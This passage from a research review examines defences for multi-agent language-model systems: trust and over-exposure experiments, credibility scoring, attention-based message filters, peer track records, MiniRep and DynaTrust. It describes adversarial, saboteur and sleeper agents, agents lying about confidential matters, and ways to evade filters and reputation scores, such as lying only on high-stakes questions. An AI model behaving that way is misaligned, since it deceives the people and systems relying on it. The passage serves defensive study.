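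Llama-3-8B was by far the most sensitive to the trust level. Of the four models, it exposed the least at τ = 0.5 and the most at τ = 0.9. GPT was the least sensitive, but its OER rose by 0.36 between the lowest and highest trust levels and DeepSeek's rose by 0.38, so a few runs could reverse their order. GPT also had the lowest average exposure, about 0.27.

For GPT and for DeepSeek on AgentScope, about four fifths of the rise in exposure came between 0.1 and 0.5 on the trust scale. Compared with the default, telling these models to distrust the seeker reduced exposure a great deal, while telling them to trust it added only seven or eight percentage points. A developer using a model like GPT could therefore reduce exposure much more by adding a warning than by removing a sentence that encourages trust. With Llama-3-8B, most of the rise came between 0.5 and 0.9.

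Comparing the frameworks shows why a developer needs to look at the level of exposure as well as its sensitivity to trust. With DeepSeek as the model, AutoGen has the lowest AD of all. But its OER at low trust is 0.379, more than three times AgentScope's. Its average OER over the three trust levels is also the highest in the table, so a developer who chose a framework by its AD would pick the one that leaked most.

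AutoGen's low AD is also partly an effect of averaging. Exposure rose with trust in some scenarios, fell in others, and in three was 0 at both low and high trust and positive only in between. The published AD of 0.007 is calculated from exposure averaged across scenarios, so these changes partly cancel out. When AD is calculated for each scenario separately, the average is more than 0.03.

LangGraph's published AD doesn't match its OERs. Rates of 0.261, 0.462 and 0.468 give a variance of 0.009, less than a third of the stated 0.030. The mistake is probably in the high-trust value, 0.468. LangGraph's results for the separate scenarios average above 0.57 at high trust, and an OER of about 0.68 would produce the stated AD. In that case LangGraph is slightly more sensitive to trust than AgentScope, as Xu and colleagues say, but if 0.468 is right, it is much less sensitive.

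With four runs, one extra disclosure moves a scenario's OER by 0.25, which limits what any single scenario can show. The averages are much more reliable. If the runs were evenly spread and independent, each average would include about 80 runs, and the standard error of a difference between two averages (the typical size of an error due to chance) would be at most about 0.08. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for Llama-3-8B's rise of 0.66 or GPT's of 0.36. AutoGen's rise of 0.18 is weaker evidence because it is only a little over twice the standard error, and because the 19 scenarios share a few plots and even the same code, 0107.

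Testing with only a few runs can also miss leaks, because an agent that keeps a secret once may reveal it on the next attempt. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a test of whether agents share information appropriately, repeating each task five times raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. Agents in the same test were much better at withholding explicit identifiers, such as credit card numbers, than details such as personal preferences. Codes are closer to identifiers, so scenarios built around codes may understate how much agents would reveal about people.

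Nobody appears to have repeated the trust experiment with more runs or newer models. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) treat the paradox as established, including the impossible rise in AD. They claim to break it with a mechanism that they tested in a numerical simulation without language models. Newer models can also over-share. In an example from *AgentCIScope*, GPT-6 Astra was asked to send an update about a job candidate and disclosed information from email and documents that it should have left out. But that test did not vary how much the agent trusted anyone.

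### Emergencies and openly malicious requests

Xu and colleagues also compared types of request. The OER was 0.41 and the AD 0.077 for emergencies and requests outside the usual scope, compared with 0.20 and 0.028 for openly malicious requests, in which the seeker impersonated someone or claimed false authority. They conclude that agents recognise obvious attacks fairly well, and that urgent requests from apparently honest colleagues are more dangerous.

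This conclusion is plausible, but the scenarios suggest another explanation. In the two scenarios with a forged order, the seeker wants the custodian to change a code to a number the seeker chose. The custodian can do that without revealing any secret. So a low OER could mean that the custodian resisted the attack, or that it obeyed and the measure didn't register it. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to count how often the custodian changed the code.

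The figure for emergencies is also less striking given that the average over all the results in the table is about 0.36. Disclosure may also be the right choice in an emergency. In one deep-sea scenario, a geologist and the custodian are deciding who should leave their vessel to collect a rock sample. Whoever stays behind needs the code to let the other back in, so the custodian can't return if she goes out without sharing it. In the warehouse fire, the manager can't carry the gold alone, and the company will fail if it burns.

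### What changed along with the trust level

The prompt set the custodian's trust, and in the simplest cases it said only that the custodian trusted Jay very much or not at all. Xu and colleagues give no sentence for τ = 0.5. They once call Llama-3-8B's result at that level "no" trust, which suggests that the prompt didn't mention trust. If so, the three values of τ are labels for distrust, no mention of trust, and trust. Nothing in the prompts makes 0.9 nine times as much trust as 0.1, or puts the default halfway between them.

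Many of the prompts also gave reasons for the level of trust. In a scenario on Mars, a medical officer wants access to scarce supplies. The custodian learns at low trust that the officer has abused medical supplies before, and at high trust that he has proved very responsible. In one version of a deep-sea scenario, the peer is careless and has no sense of confidentiality, while his rival is serious about his work. Elsewhere, in the high-trust prompt, the two agents have worked together many times. These prompts change the evidence about the peer as well as the trust in him.

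An agent that opens the medical store for a responsible officer and refuses one who has abused it is sensibly calibrating its trust, but the OER would still count this as exposure that rises with trust. To show that trust itself makes agents careless, an experiment would need to keep the peer's record constant and change only the sentence about trust, or make the agent more trusting than the record supports.

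Some of the scenarios lack a clear secret. In one, the custodian has collected rare plant specimens. Its stated duty is to keep the plants safe, but its job also includes teaching a new biologist to identify and process them. Qwen's OER in this scenario was 0.8 at low trust and 1.0 at both higher levels. Xu and colleagues publish the prompts but not the minimum necessary information for each scenario, so a reader can't tell what Qwen disclosed that it should have withheld.

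A more basic doubt is what τ controlled besides the choice of sentence. Xu and colleagues write that trust affects leaks through two "predefined channels". One is a gating function, κ(τ), which adjusts how strictly the custodian checks, anonymises or refuses a request. The other is a detail function, *r*(τ), which controls how much extra description the custodian gives, such as whether it adds records of individuals. They say that AgentScope uses a fixed mapping from τ to both functions, and that AutoGen has checks that depend on τ.

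If this means that software relaxed the rules and asked for more detail as τ rose, the experiment built in much of the effect it was meant to test. An agent with weaker checks and instructions to say more will leak more, whatever it has read about Jay. Alternatively, κ and *r* may only describe how a model might respond to the prompt. Xu and colleagues give no formula for either, and they plan to log both in future work to verify the causal link. Until someone logs them, we can't tell from the results how much of the rise came from trust.

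Something besides the trust sentence may have affected the results in one scenario. The seeker is the expedition's AI ethics officer, and the custodian's published prompt contains "you trust Jay very much" twice and no sentence of distrust. Even so, Llama-3-8B's OER was 0 at the two lower levels and 1 at the highest. A misprint is the most likely explanation, but if the agents did receive the published text, the wording about trust can't account for the difference.

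Small changes in wording can greatly change how much agents disclose without any change in trust. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had personal agents divide up work for four employees of a simulated company. Two of the employees had told colleagues in confidence that they wanted to avoid Bob because of repeated harassment. One of the two had to be paired with him, and other agents kept asking the two employees' agents why they would not take the task. Without any instruction about confidentiality, 71 percent of the agents revealed the wish to avoid Bob. This fell to 29 percent when the agents were told not to reveal private matters or hint at them, and to 1 percent when the instruction was stronger and more specific. Each condition had 140 agents, running on seven models.

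That fall of 70 percentage points is about as large as Llama-3-8B's rise between low and high trust. In many of the trust scenarios, the custodian is also told to keep a secret, so a model could easily read "you don't trust Jay at all" as "don't tell Jay". The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants fewer leaks. It does matter for the paradox, because an agent that is only keeping a secret from Jay could be as willing as before to accept his figures and help with his work.

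Even for disclosure alone, the same instruction did not affect every secret equally. Taraz and colleagues gave the agents a second private fact, that their employee was badly prepared for the task she preferred. It came from the same private conversation as the wish to avoid Bob. Between 12 and 25 percent of the agents revealed it, with slightly more doing so under the strongest instruction than under the middle one. The agents seem to have treated this fact as normal work information. A single trust level would have the same weakness if it protected only what a model already identifies as secret.

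### Whether trust raised task success

The evidence that trust improves cooperation is much weaker than the evidence that it increases exposure. Xu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B's task success was 0.05 at low trust, 0.22 without a trust sentence and 0.71 at high trust. These are the same as its over-exposure rates (OER). The chart they cite for task success plots the OER, and they define no measures other than the OER and AD, so they appear to have reported the OER a second time as task success.

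The seeker's goal in many scenarios explains how this could happen. If the seeker's task is to get a code that the custodian must not reveal, the seeker succeeds exactly when the custodian over-exposes information. The two rates will then rise together in any experiment, with any model. A developer would learn nothing from this about the case that matters in practice, where the budgeting agent needs a total and the question is whether it can get one without the salary list.

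Measuring success separately from leaks would require a task whose correct result differs from the secret. In the payroll task, a researcher could count how often the reply contains the right total, how often it contains individual salaries, and how often it contains the total without any salaries. *PAC-BENCH* (2026) similarly scores task completion, privacy and the two together, and compares the results with those of agents that have no privacy rules. With such scores, a researcher could tell whether more trust improves the work, increases leaks, or does both.

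### Whether one mechanism causes both

The experiment has no separate measure of success, so it can't show that success and exposure have a common cause. Tests in which agents need private information to finish their work give some support for a link between the two. In *MAGPIE*, a set of such tasks published in June 2025, the success rate was 6.3 percent where agents leaked a tenth or less of the private information, against an average of 29.7 percent.

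This correlation could arise in several ways. For example, agents that negotiated for longer may have had more time both to reach a deal and to leak information. Leaking also doesn't guarantee success. In a later benchmark of the same name with 200 tasks, *MAGPIE* (2025), GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1 percent of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7 percent, despite explicit instructions to protect it. The agents still struggled to agree or complete the tasks.

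Work on ordinary collaboration supports a more modest claim, that agents often leak information because they cooperate and not because someone attacks them. *Loose Lips* (2026) describes this as a tension between agents that share a goal but have private interests, and studies how one agent can draw out what another remembers over several turns of conversation. A general push towards helpfulness therefore probably increases leaks, but it doesn't follow that a developer has to accept those leaks to get the help.

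The formula that Xu and colleagues offer for the probability of a leak doesn't settle the matter. It is

*p* = σ(β₀ + ω₁α₁ + … + ωₙαₙ),

where each α is a factor that might affect leaks, such as trust, each ω is the weight of that factor, β₀ sets the starting level, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They require every weight to be zero or more. The formula therefore assumes that more trust never reduces leaks, and they report no weights estimated from the experiment. It also contains no term for task success, so it can't express the link between success and exposure that the paradox needs.

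Taken literally, their two channels count against the paradox. Strictness and detail are separate functions, and both depend on τ only because the researchers defined them that way. A developer could let the payroll agent explain its total in as much detail as the budgeting agent requests, including the method and the dates covered, while keeping the check on individual salaries just as strict. Xu and colleagues also report two defences that lowered exposure at high trust without much loss of task success, though they give no separate figures for success there either.

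Stricter limits on disclosure can cause harm that neither the OER nor a simple success rate would measure. In the experiment by Taraz and colleagues, 38 percent of the agents avoided deception when their prompt did not mention confidentiality. When the prompt included the ordinary instruction to protect private matters, fewer agents revealed the secret, but only 20 percent avoided deception. The rest made false claims about who was suited to the work, or gave a true but secondary reason as if it were the real one.

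## Weighting what each agent says

Weighting affects only how much a system believes each agent. If the system combines agents' answers by equal vote, a compromised agent has as much influence as a careful one. The system can do better by learning which agents are usually right or by detecting that something is wrong with a message.

### How a credibility score changes

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) gives each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1 and uses it to weight the agent's answers. Every agent starts at 0.5, and its score changes after each question.

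The system first combines the agents' answers. If the agents work alone, it turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, takes a weighted average of these lists, and picks the answer closest to that average. If the agents exchange messages, another language model, the coordinator, reads their answers and scores and writes the final answer. In that case the weight is only a number in the coordinator's prompt, and nothing forces the coordinator to apply it consistently.

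A judge then rates the final answer and gives the whole team a reward between −1 and 1. The system estimates how much each agent contributed to the answer and updates the agent's credibility score (CrS):

CrS_new = CrS_old × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

The learning rate η sets how fast scores change. Suppose an agent has a score of 0.5, η is 0.1, and the team gave a bad answer (a reward of −1), with the agent's contribution measured at 0.6. Its new score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.47.

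Each agent's contribution is hard to measure. One method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward when that agent joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could have joined.

For example, agent A may have the right answer while agent B has a wrong answer but more weight. An empty team earns a reward of 0, A alone earns 1, and B alone earns −1. Together they give the wrong answer and earn −1. A adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its average contribution is 0.5. B changes the reward by −1 if it joins first and by −2 if it joins second, so its average contribution is −1.5.

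With these numbers, the published update formula would raise the wrong agent's score and lower the right agent's, because it multiplies their contributions of −1.5 and 0.5 by the reward of −1. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe contribution as a measure of influence, whether good or bad, so their software may ignore the sign of the contribution. In that case, the wrong agent would lose 15 percent of its score and the right one 5 percent.

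Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because five agents can form 31 different teams and each team needs its own answer and reward. If the agents talk to each other, each smaller team would need to hold its own conversation too. In these cases, the researchers have a language model read the conversation and divide the credit among the agents.

The scores in both published examples of this judge at work fit a slightly different formula, which subtracts 0.2, an equal share for five agents, from each contribution. An agent that contributed less than its share to a wrong answer therefore gains credit, which can't happen under the published formula. The agent in the calculation above would end at 0.48 instead of 0.47. Because the change affects all five agents almost equally, it hardly alters their relative weights.

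One of the examples also shows that the judge's decisions can be questionable. The correct answer was B, but one agent answered C at every stage, and the team submitted C. The judge gave this agent a contribution of 0.2, so its score did not change and remained the highest of the five. Two agents that had first answered B received 0.4 each and lost credit.

### How two agents can outvote three

A faithful minority can win a weighted vote once the scores are far enough apart. With two faithful agents and three adversarial ones, each adversary's score has to fall below two thirds of a faithful agent's score. Suppose η is 0.1 and the three adversaries share the blame for each wrong answer equally. Each wrong answer then cuts their scores by about 3.3 percent, and after 12 wrong answers the faithful pair has the larger total. From then on the team earns positive rewards, and the faithful agents'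 lead grows.

All of this depends on the judge recognising wrong answers. If it rewards them, the formula raises the adversaries' scores, and their majority gains influence with every question. Ebrahimi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge in their main tests. When they replaced it with Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter model, their best team's accuracy on school maths problems fell by 54 percent. They don't say clearly whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the original 75.5 percent, but either way accuracy ended up far below the 65 percent the team had reached without any scores. Llama 3.2 sometimes returned only two contributions for a team of five.

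GPT-4o mini was also unreliable at judging programming problems. It often gave full marks to code that didn't work, even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. The researchers acknowledge that if a judge is good enough to score answers reliably, it might be better to give it the task directly. Credibility scores therefore make most sense where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where the truth comes out later. For instance, the company could eventually check last month's payroll total against its bank statement.

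### Results with a hostile majority

In the main experiment, each team had five agents running on the same small model: Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters), Mistral (seven billion) or Qwen2.5 (seven billion). Three of the five were prompted to introduce subtle errors without revealing that they were doing so. The agents exchanged messages over six randomly chosen links or along a chain ordered by credibility. The baseline was the same coordinator without the scores.

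The table gives the accuracy achieved with credibility scores on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on maths and statistics (MMLU) and open-ended research questions (ResearchQA). Brackets show the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Model and links | GSM8K | MMLU | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, random | 47.5% (+8) | 35.5% (+15) | 52% (+51) |
| Llama 3.2, chain | 43% (+20) | 44% (+16) | 84% (+20) |
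| Mistral, random | 12% (+6) | 21% (+9) | 86% (+14) |
| Mistral, chain | 13% (+11) | 32% (+6) | 77% (−7) |
| Qwen2.5, random | 75.5% (+10.5) | 43% (+25.5) | 59% (+17) |
| Qwen2.5, chain | 60% (+10) | 52% (+10) | 90% (+5) |

On harder maths problems, the gains for Llama and Mistral were between 5.5 and 15 points.

With the scores, accuracy fell by 7 points for Mistral on ResearchQA in the chain and rose by 5 to 51 points elsewhere. This contradicts the claim by Ebrahimi and colleagues that the scores raised accuracy by 6 to 30 points for every model and task. The 51-point gain is suspicious because Llama's baseline was only 1 percent. The same model reached 64 percent on ResearchQA in a chain without scores, so something other than the adversaries may have gone wrong with that baseline. Without that result, the largest gain is 25.5 points.

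Some of the accuracies are very low even with the scores. Mistral got 21 percent on MMLU with random links, while guessing would get about 25 percent because each question has four options. A team this inaccurate would be of little use to a developer, even if it resisted its adversaries well.

A comparison with simpler methods raises more doubts. On 100 GSM8K questions, a plain majority vote beat the credibility scores, and on MMLU it came second to them. It is odd for a majority vote to do so well when three of the five agents are pushing wrong answers. The researchers explain that the adversaries occasionally switched to the correct answer during the conversation, perhaps because a faithful agent had persuaded them. If one adversary switched and both faithful agents kept to the right answer, most of the votes were correct, so those questions don't test whether a faithful minority can prevail.

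In another test, accuracy on MMLU stayed close to 31 percent as the number of adversaries varied from one to four. Ebrahimi and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that the system gained almost nothing from having four faithful agents instead of one.

### Weighting answers after agents have talked

Weighting the final answers may come too late if the agents have already changed each other's answers. Suppose the two faithful agents each have a weight of 0.8 and the three adversaries each have 0.3. The faithful agents win by 1.6 to 0.9. But if the adversaries persuade one of them, the weight it earned through its good record counts toward the wrong answer, which then wins by 1.7 to 0.8.

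Something like this may have happened on programming problems. In a sample of 50, a single faithful agent solved 32 percent before talking to the others and 16 percent afterwards. The coordinator with credibility scores solved 16 percent when the agents formed a chain and 12 percent with random links, so the weights recovered none of the loss. This was partly because the judge misjudged much of the code.

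The evidence from other tasks is mixed. On GSM8K, Llama agents that didn't talk to each other reached 54 percent with equal weights and 57.6 percent with credibility scores, both higher than the 47.5 percent with credibility scores and random links. On the harder maths problems, agents that talked reached 40 percent, compared with about 33 percent for those that didn't. The system combined the answers differently when the agents worked alone, so the difference isn't due only to the conversation.

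*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) describes a system that counts only which agents supported or opposed each answer and ignores the text of their arguments. Three models, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion) and GPT-4.1 nano, proposed answers, challenged one another and conceded points over three rounds. Most of them were larger than the agents in the credibility tests, though far from the strongest models of 2026. The system ignores the arguments because a model that reads them can itself be misled. On one set of questions, persuasive adversaries succeeded more often against such a model than against a plain vote. The coordinator in the credibility system also reads the agents' answers, so it may have the same weakness.

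The weights come from about 25 questions with known answers, which replace the judge. For a yes-or-no question, if an agent is right with probability *p*, its weight is

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

An agent that is right 60 percent of the time gets a weight of about 0.41. An agent that is right only 20 percent of the time gets −1.39, so its "yes" counts as strong evidence for "no". In tests with an adversary, the compromised agents were right 18 to 24 percent of the time and the genuine ones 55 to 66 percent. The system adjusts these figures before using them, but the compromised agents' weights are still negative. An agent that is consistently wrong can therefore make the team more accurate than it would be without an attack. The formula for credibility scores can't produce this gain, because it only moves an unreliable agent's weight towards zero.

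On yes-or-no questions, the two rounds of discussion after the agents' first proposals made a net difference to only 17 of 4,500 decisions. A developer could therefore weight the answers agents give before they talk and lose almost nothing. Discussion mattered more when there were more possible answers.

Negative weights work only if the agent keeps lying. Stan and Napoletano found that if an agent behaves well on the questions with known answers and turns hostile later, it keeps its favourable weight until someone re-estimates it. Attackers can also defeat the method by taking turns to lie. When all three models agreed, they were wrong 18 percent of the time, and changing the weights cannot overturn a unanimous answer as long as every weight stays positive.

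### Judging the message by a model's attention

Another approach is to stop a bad message before it persuades anyone. A filter built by He and colleagues does this by scoring each message on six properties, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It doesn't need a record of the sender, because it takes its scores from the internal activity of a model that reads the message.

In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. The filter uses the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each head calculates its own set of influences. The filter gives the model the task, the earlier conversation and the new message. For each head, it measures the attention from the last token to the tokens of the message. It then averages over the layers, which leaves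 32 numbers for the message. Six logistic regressions, which are simple statistical models, use these numbers to estimate the probability of each kind of violation.

He et al. trained the regressions on more than 20,000 messages, where each bad message violates only one property. Some of the violations are more blatant than real attacks are likely to be. For example, a message that is supposed to be factually wrong states that Kim Jong-il is alive, and an irrelevant one answers a sum about apples with facts about honey.

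The filter blocks a message when one of the probabilities exceeds its threshold. Each threshold is set to maximize the share of bad messages caught minus the share of good messages flagged. For relevance, the filter caught 99 percent of the irrelevant messages and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the relevant ones. For factual accuracy, it caught 91 percent of the messages with errors but also flagged 33 percent of those without. When the factual score is uncertain, the system therefore queries Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model with access to Google Search. This helps with public facts but not with information that isn't on the web, such as a payroll total.

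Against four kinds of attack on teams of Llama agents, the filter caught 77 to 90 percent of the malicious messages. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the same six properties, caught only 50 to 68 percent and took about 12 seconds per message instead of 0.4. The comparison favours the filter, because its regressions were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-4o had only a description of the properties.

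The filter also reduced the damage to the team's work. One attack tries to make the whole team refuse its task. On physics questions in a team where every agent could talk to every other, it succeeded 94.6 percent of the time without the filter and 23.5 percent with it. Another attack, which inserts errors into an agent's messages, raised the team's error rate from 39.6 to 74.5 percent. The filter brought the rate down to 49.1 percent, removing nearly three quarters of the added errors. When the agents ran on GPT-4o and the filter still used the small Llama model, the filter cut the success rate of the refusal attack from 89.7 to 15.9 percent.

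Wrongly blocked messages are a bigger problem than these results suggest, because attacks are rare in most systems. When there was no attack, the filter flagged about 7 to 10 percent of the messages on questions that the team answered correctly. If 10 of every 1,000 messages were malicious, it would catch eight or nine of them but also block about 80 harmless ones.

He et al. did not test the filter against attackers who know about it. They argue that such attackers would need access to its scores to adjust their messages, which they consider unrealistic. But they released their code and training data, and anyone can download the Llama model, so an attacker could build a close copy of the filter and test messages on it until one passed.

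### Teaching an agent to use a peer's record

Credibility scores and filters are applied from outside the agents, whereas *Epistemic Context Learning* gives the deciding agent a record of its peers' earlier answers. In its main tests, the agent sees how four peers answered five earlier questions and then how they answer a new one. The published example doesn't mark which earlier answers were right, so the agent has to work that out. This may explain why small models were much worse at finding the reliable peer when the questions were hard.

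Small models mostly ignored their peers' track records if they received all the information at once. The researchers trained models with one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong, then swapped their roles. When a Qwen model with three billion parameters could read both peers' reasoning on maths problems, its accuracy fell only from 86.5 to 81.1 percent after the swap, so it had mainly been judging the peers' arguments.

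The researchers therefore divided the task into two steps. The agent first sees only the record and describes how reliable each peer is, or names the best one. It then sees its own description, the new question and the new answers, but not the record. During training, the model can earn one reward for naming the right peer and another for answering correctly. Without the two steps, the reward for naming the right peer lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on the maths problems from 73 to 62.2 percent when the model saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning. The model had learned to guess from the current answers which peer was reliable.

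In the adversarial version of the main tests, one peer always argued for the right answer and the other three argued for wrong ones. A trained four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 82 to 86 percent on general knowledge questions, depending on the training method, versus 70 percent when it had no record.

*Epistemic Context Learning* also tests the two steps on much stronger models, without extra training. On 40 graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 90 to 100 percent and GPT-5.2's from 92.5 to 97.5 percent, gains of only four questions and two. When GPT-5.2 could also read the peers' reasoning, one version of the method lowered its score from 87.5 to 82.5 percent. Strong models may benefit from a peer's record, but they were already doing well without it, and these tests guaranteed that one peer would always be right.

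### A reliable peer that relays a falsehood

Weighting messages by the sender's record helps when a known liar sends something that looks sound, and filtering them by content helps when a trusted agent contradicts itself or sends something irrelevant to the task. Both methods struggle when a trusted agent relays a plausible falsehood, such as a payroll agent that reports $50,000 from an incomplete database. The agent's good record gives the error more weight, and a filter is unlikely to catch it because the message is clear, relevant and consistent.

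*Epistemic Context Learning* repeated the swap on larger models to measure how much damage a trusted peer can do. Gemini 3 Flash answered 85.6 percent of the general knowledge questions correctly with no peers, and 96.7 percent when the reliable peer stayed reliable. Its accuracy fell to 46.7 percent when that peer gave a wrong answer and a previously unreliable one gave the right answer, so trusting the peers' track records made it much less accurate than working alone.

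GPT-5-mini's score fell only from 85.6 to 81.1 percent, and it scored 80 percent when working alone. It seems to have checked the answers itself and relied less on the record. It also gained less from the record, about one percentage point compared with 12 for Gemini.

These figures give a rough idea of when relying on the record pays. If the trusted peer is wrong on a share *q* of the questions, Gemini's expected accuracy is

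96.7 − 50*q*

percent. This is better than working alone as long as *q* is below about 0.22. For honest mistakes, that leaves a comfortable margin. An attacker, however, could have the peer lie only on the few questions where a wrong answer does the most harm, and the average would hardly change.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of judgement for teams of agents that debate a question. Its example is a problem about the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the right answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). The malicious agents win the vote if each has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest one.

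MiniRep adjusts each agent's weight according to its current answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters estimates whether the answer is correct, and the system also checks how closely it matches the other agents' answers. Another component checks for signs of manipulation, such as an unexpected change of position between rounds. The system also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, because they are not independent sources.

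Under attack, teams using MiniRep averaged 61.95 percent on maths problems, compared with 54.37 percent for the best alternative. The alternatives included a majority vote and several reputation systems that rely on past behaviour. MiniRep beat all of them in 84 of 112 combinations of attack, team and choice of compromised agents. Without attacks, its results were mixed across tasks, but it was 7.5 points ahead on the maths problems.

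Checking an agent's current answer helps only when there is something to check it against. If ten agents work out the centre of a circle, their answers can be compared, and a small model can follow the algebra. But if only the payroll agent can read the payroll database and it reports a total of $50,000, there is no second answer to compare, and a verifier that sees only the message can't recalculate the total.

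## Trust scores that fall after bad behaviour

A sleeper agent behaves well and builds up a good record until a trigger, such as a certain phrase or type of task, makes it act maliciously. Giving an agent's answers less weight doesn't stop it from sending requests, so some systems also cut it off when its trust score falls too low.

### Counting good and bad acts

Many of these scores descend from work on online auctions. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to estimate from past feedback how a buyer or seller will behave next. If *a* is the count of good acts and *b* the count of bad ones, trust is

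*T* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Both counts start at one, so a stranger scores 0.5. A seller with seven good sales and one bad one has *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, which gives 0.8. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible rate of good behaviour is, given the evidence. The score is the mean of that distribution. It doesn't show how much evidence there is, because counts of 8 and 2 give the same score as counts of 80 and 20.

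Jøsang and Ismail also added a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old evidence each time new evidence arrives. Suppose an agent performs 25 good acts and then turns bad. Without forgetting, it takes 25 bad acts to bring its score down to 0.5. If the old evidence shrinks by a tenth each time, seven bad acts are enough to bring the score below 0.5. The drawback is that old bad acts lose their weight just as quickly.

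People can cheat trust scores. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, and two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. A seller with a bad record could also start again under a new name.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) tested the Beta score on language models. Five agents negotiated a series of 20 deals while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the agents reported good and bad behaviour by the others, and a formula that gave older reports less weight turned the reports into scores. In the main setting, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 89.5 to 95.4 percent of assessments.

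But the saboteur's average score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, because the agents reported far less bad behaviour by the saboteur than good behaviour by everyone else. A system that removed agents below 0.3 would probably have kept the saboteur. Showing agents the scores didn't significantly increase the number of agreements either. Grok agents reached agreement up to 23 percentage points more often than agents without scores, but only when their instructions also explained how to use the scores. A developer therefore needs a rule for what happens to an agent with a low score, and a formula that lets a bad agent's score fall far enough to trigger the rule.

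### Why one bad act counts for more than one good act

In the original formula, a good act and a bad act of equal weight cancel out. This works poorly for agents with database access, because one malicious instruction can do more harm than hundreds of routine ones do good. Designers therefore multiply the weight of bad acts by a penalty factor.

An agent with a good count of 19 and a bad count of 1 has a score of 0.95. If each violation adds 10 to the bad count, the first lowers the score to 19/30, or 0.63. The next three lower it to 0.48, 0.38 and 0.32, and the fifth to 19/70, or 0.27. Without the penalty, each violation would add only 1, and the agent would need 44 violations to fall below 0.3.

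Recovery is much slower. After the fifth violation the bad count is 51, so the good count must also reach 51 for the score to return to 0.5. That takes 32 good acts in a row, and returning to 0.95 would take 950.

An honest agent pays the same penalty for an accident, whether it made a mistake or the checker did. If the system judges a share *e* of an agent's acts to be bad, the agent's score settles near

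(1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* + 10*e*).

The trust score is 0.83 for an agent that commits violations in 2 percent of its acts and 0.47 for one that commits them in 10 percent. If the violation rate is above about 19 percent, the score eventually falls below 0.3.

The effect of an accidental violation also depends on when it happens. If both counts start at one, an agent whose first violation follows three or fewer good acts drops below 0.3. The same violation after 100 good acts only lowers the score to 0.90. The formula therefore penalises newcomers most, though they may be honest, and penalises agents with long good records least, even though a sleeper agent tries to build up just such a record.

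### From a suspicious instruction to a replaced agent

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defends against sleeper agents using a Beta score with a penalty. It screens every instruction one agent sends to another.

A small model, the Fast Auditor, classes the instruction as benign, ambiguous or harmful. If it is benign, the system delivers it. Otherwise, the system sends it to a jury of other agents whose roles fit the subject and whose trust scores are high enough. The system temporarily resets the jurors' roles so that they act as judges instead of programmers or testers.

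Each juror estimates how risky the instruction is, from 0 to 1, and how confident it is in that estimate. The system turns a risk above a threshold, such as 0.85, into a vote of "harmful" and anything lower into a vote of "safe". It then weights each vote by the juror's trust score times its confidence:

risk = (total weight of "harmful" votes) / (total weight of all votes).

Suppose the budgeting agent asks the payroll agent for home addresses. Two jurors with weights of 0.72 and 0.40 vote "harmful", and one with a weight of 0.54 votes "safe". The risk is the weight of the "harmful" votes divided by the weight of all the votes, which is 1.12/1.66, or about 0.67. The threshold for voting "harmful" makes the jury rather forgiving. If all three jurors had put the risk at 0.8, each would have voted "safe" and the combined risk would have been zero.

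The verdict then changes the sender's score. A safe instruction adds to the sender's good count, and an unsafe one adds a much larger amount to the sender's bad count. Both amounts are larger for critical tasks, such as writing code.

When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system creates a copy with the same role and abilities but without the original's memory. It gives the copy the original's connections and a clean trust score, and then cuts every link to the original.

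### How much the changing score adds

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of agents that write code. The tests included five ordinary programming tasks from HumanEval for every attack based on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Some of the programming agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then injected malicious instructions or code. The teams ran on four frameworks (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev) and five models from 2025 or earlier (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini).

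The researchers also tested incomplete versions of the system to see what each part contributed. The table shows their results averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model. Defence success excludes attacks that the underlying model refused by itself.

| Version | Defence success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Everything except the changing trust score | 80.2% | 6.6% |
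| Full system | 92.3% | 2.4% |

With 100 attacks among 500 harmless tasks, the full system would stop about 92 attacks and wrongly flag 12 harmless tasks. Without the changing score, it would stop 80 attacks and wrongly flag 33 harmless tasks. Keeping a history therefore seems to help with both, though the system would stop most attacks without it.

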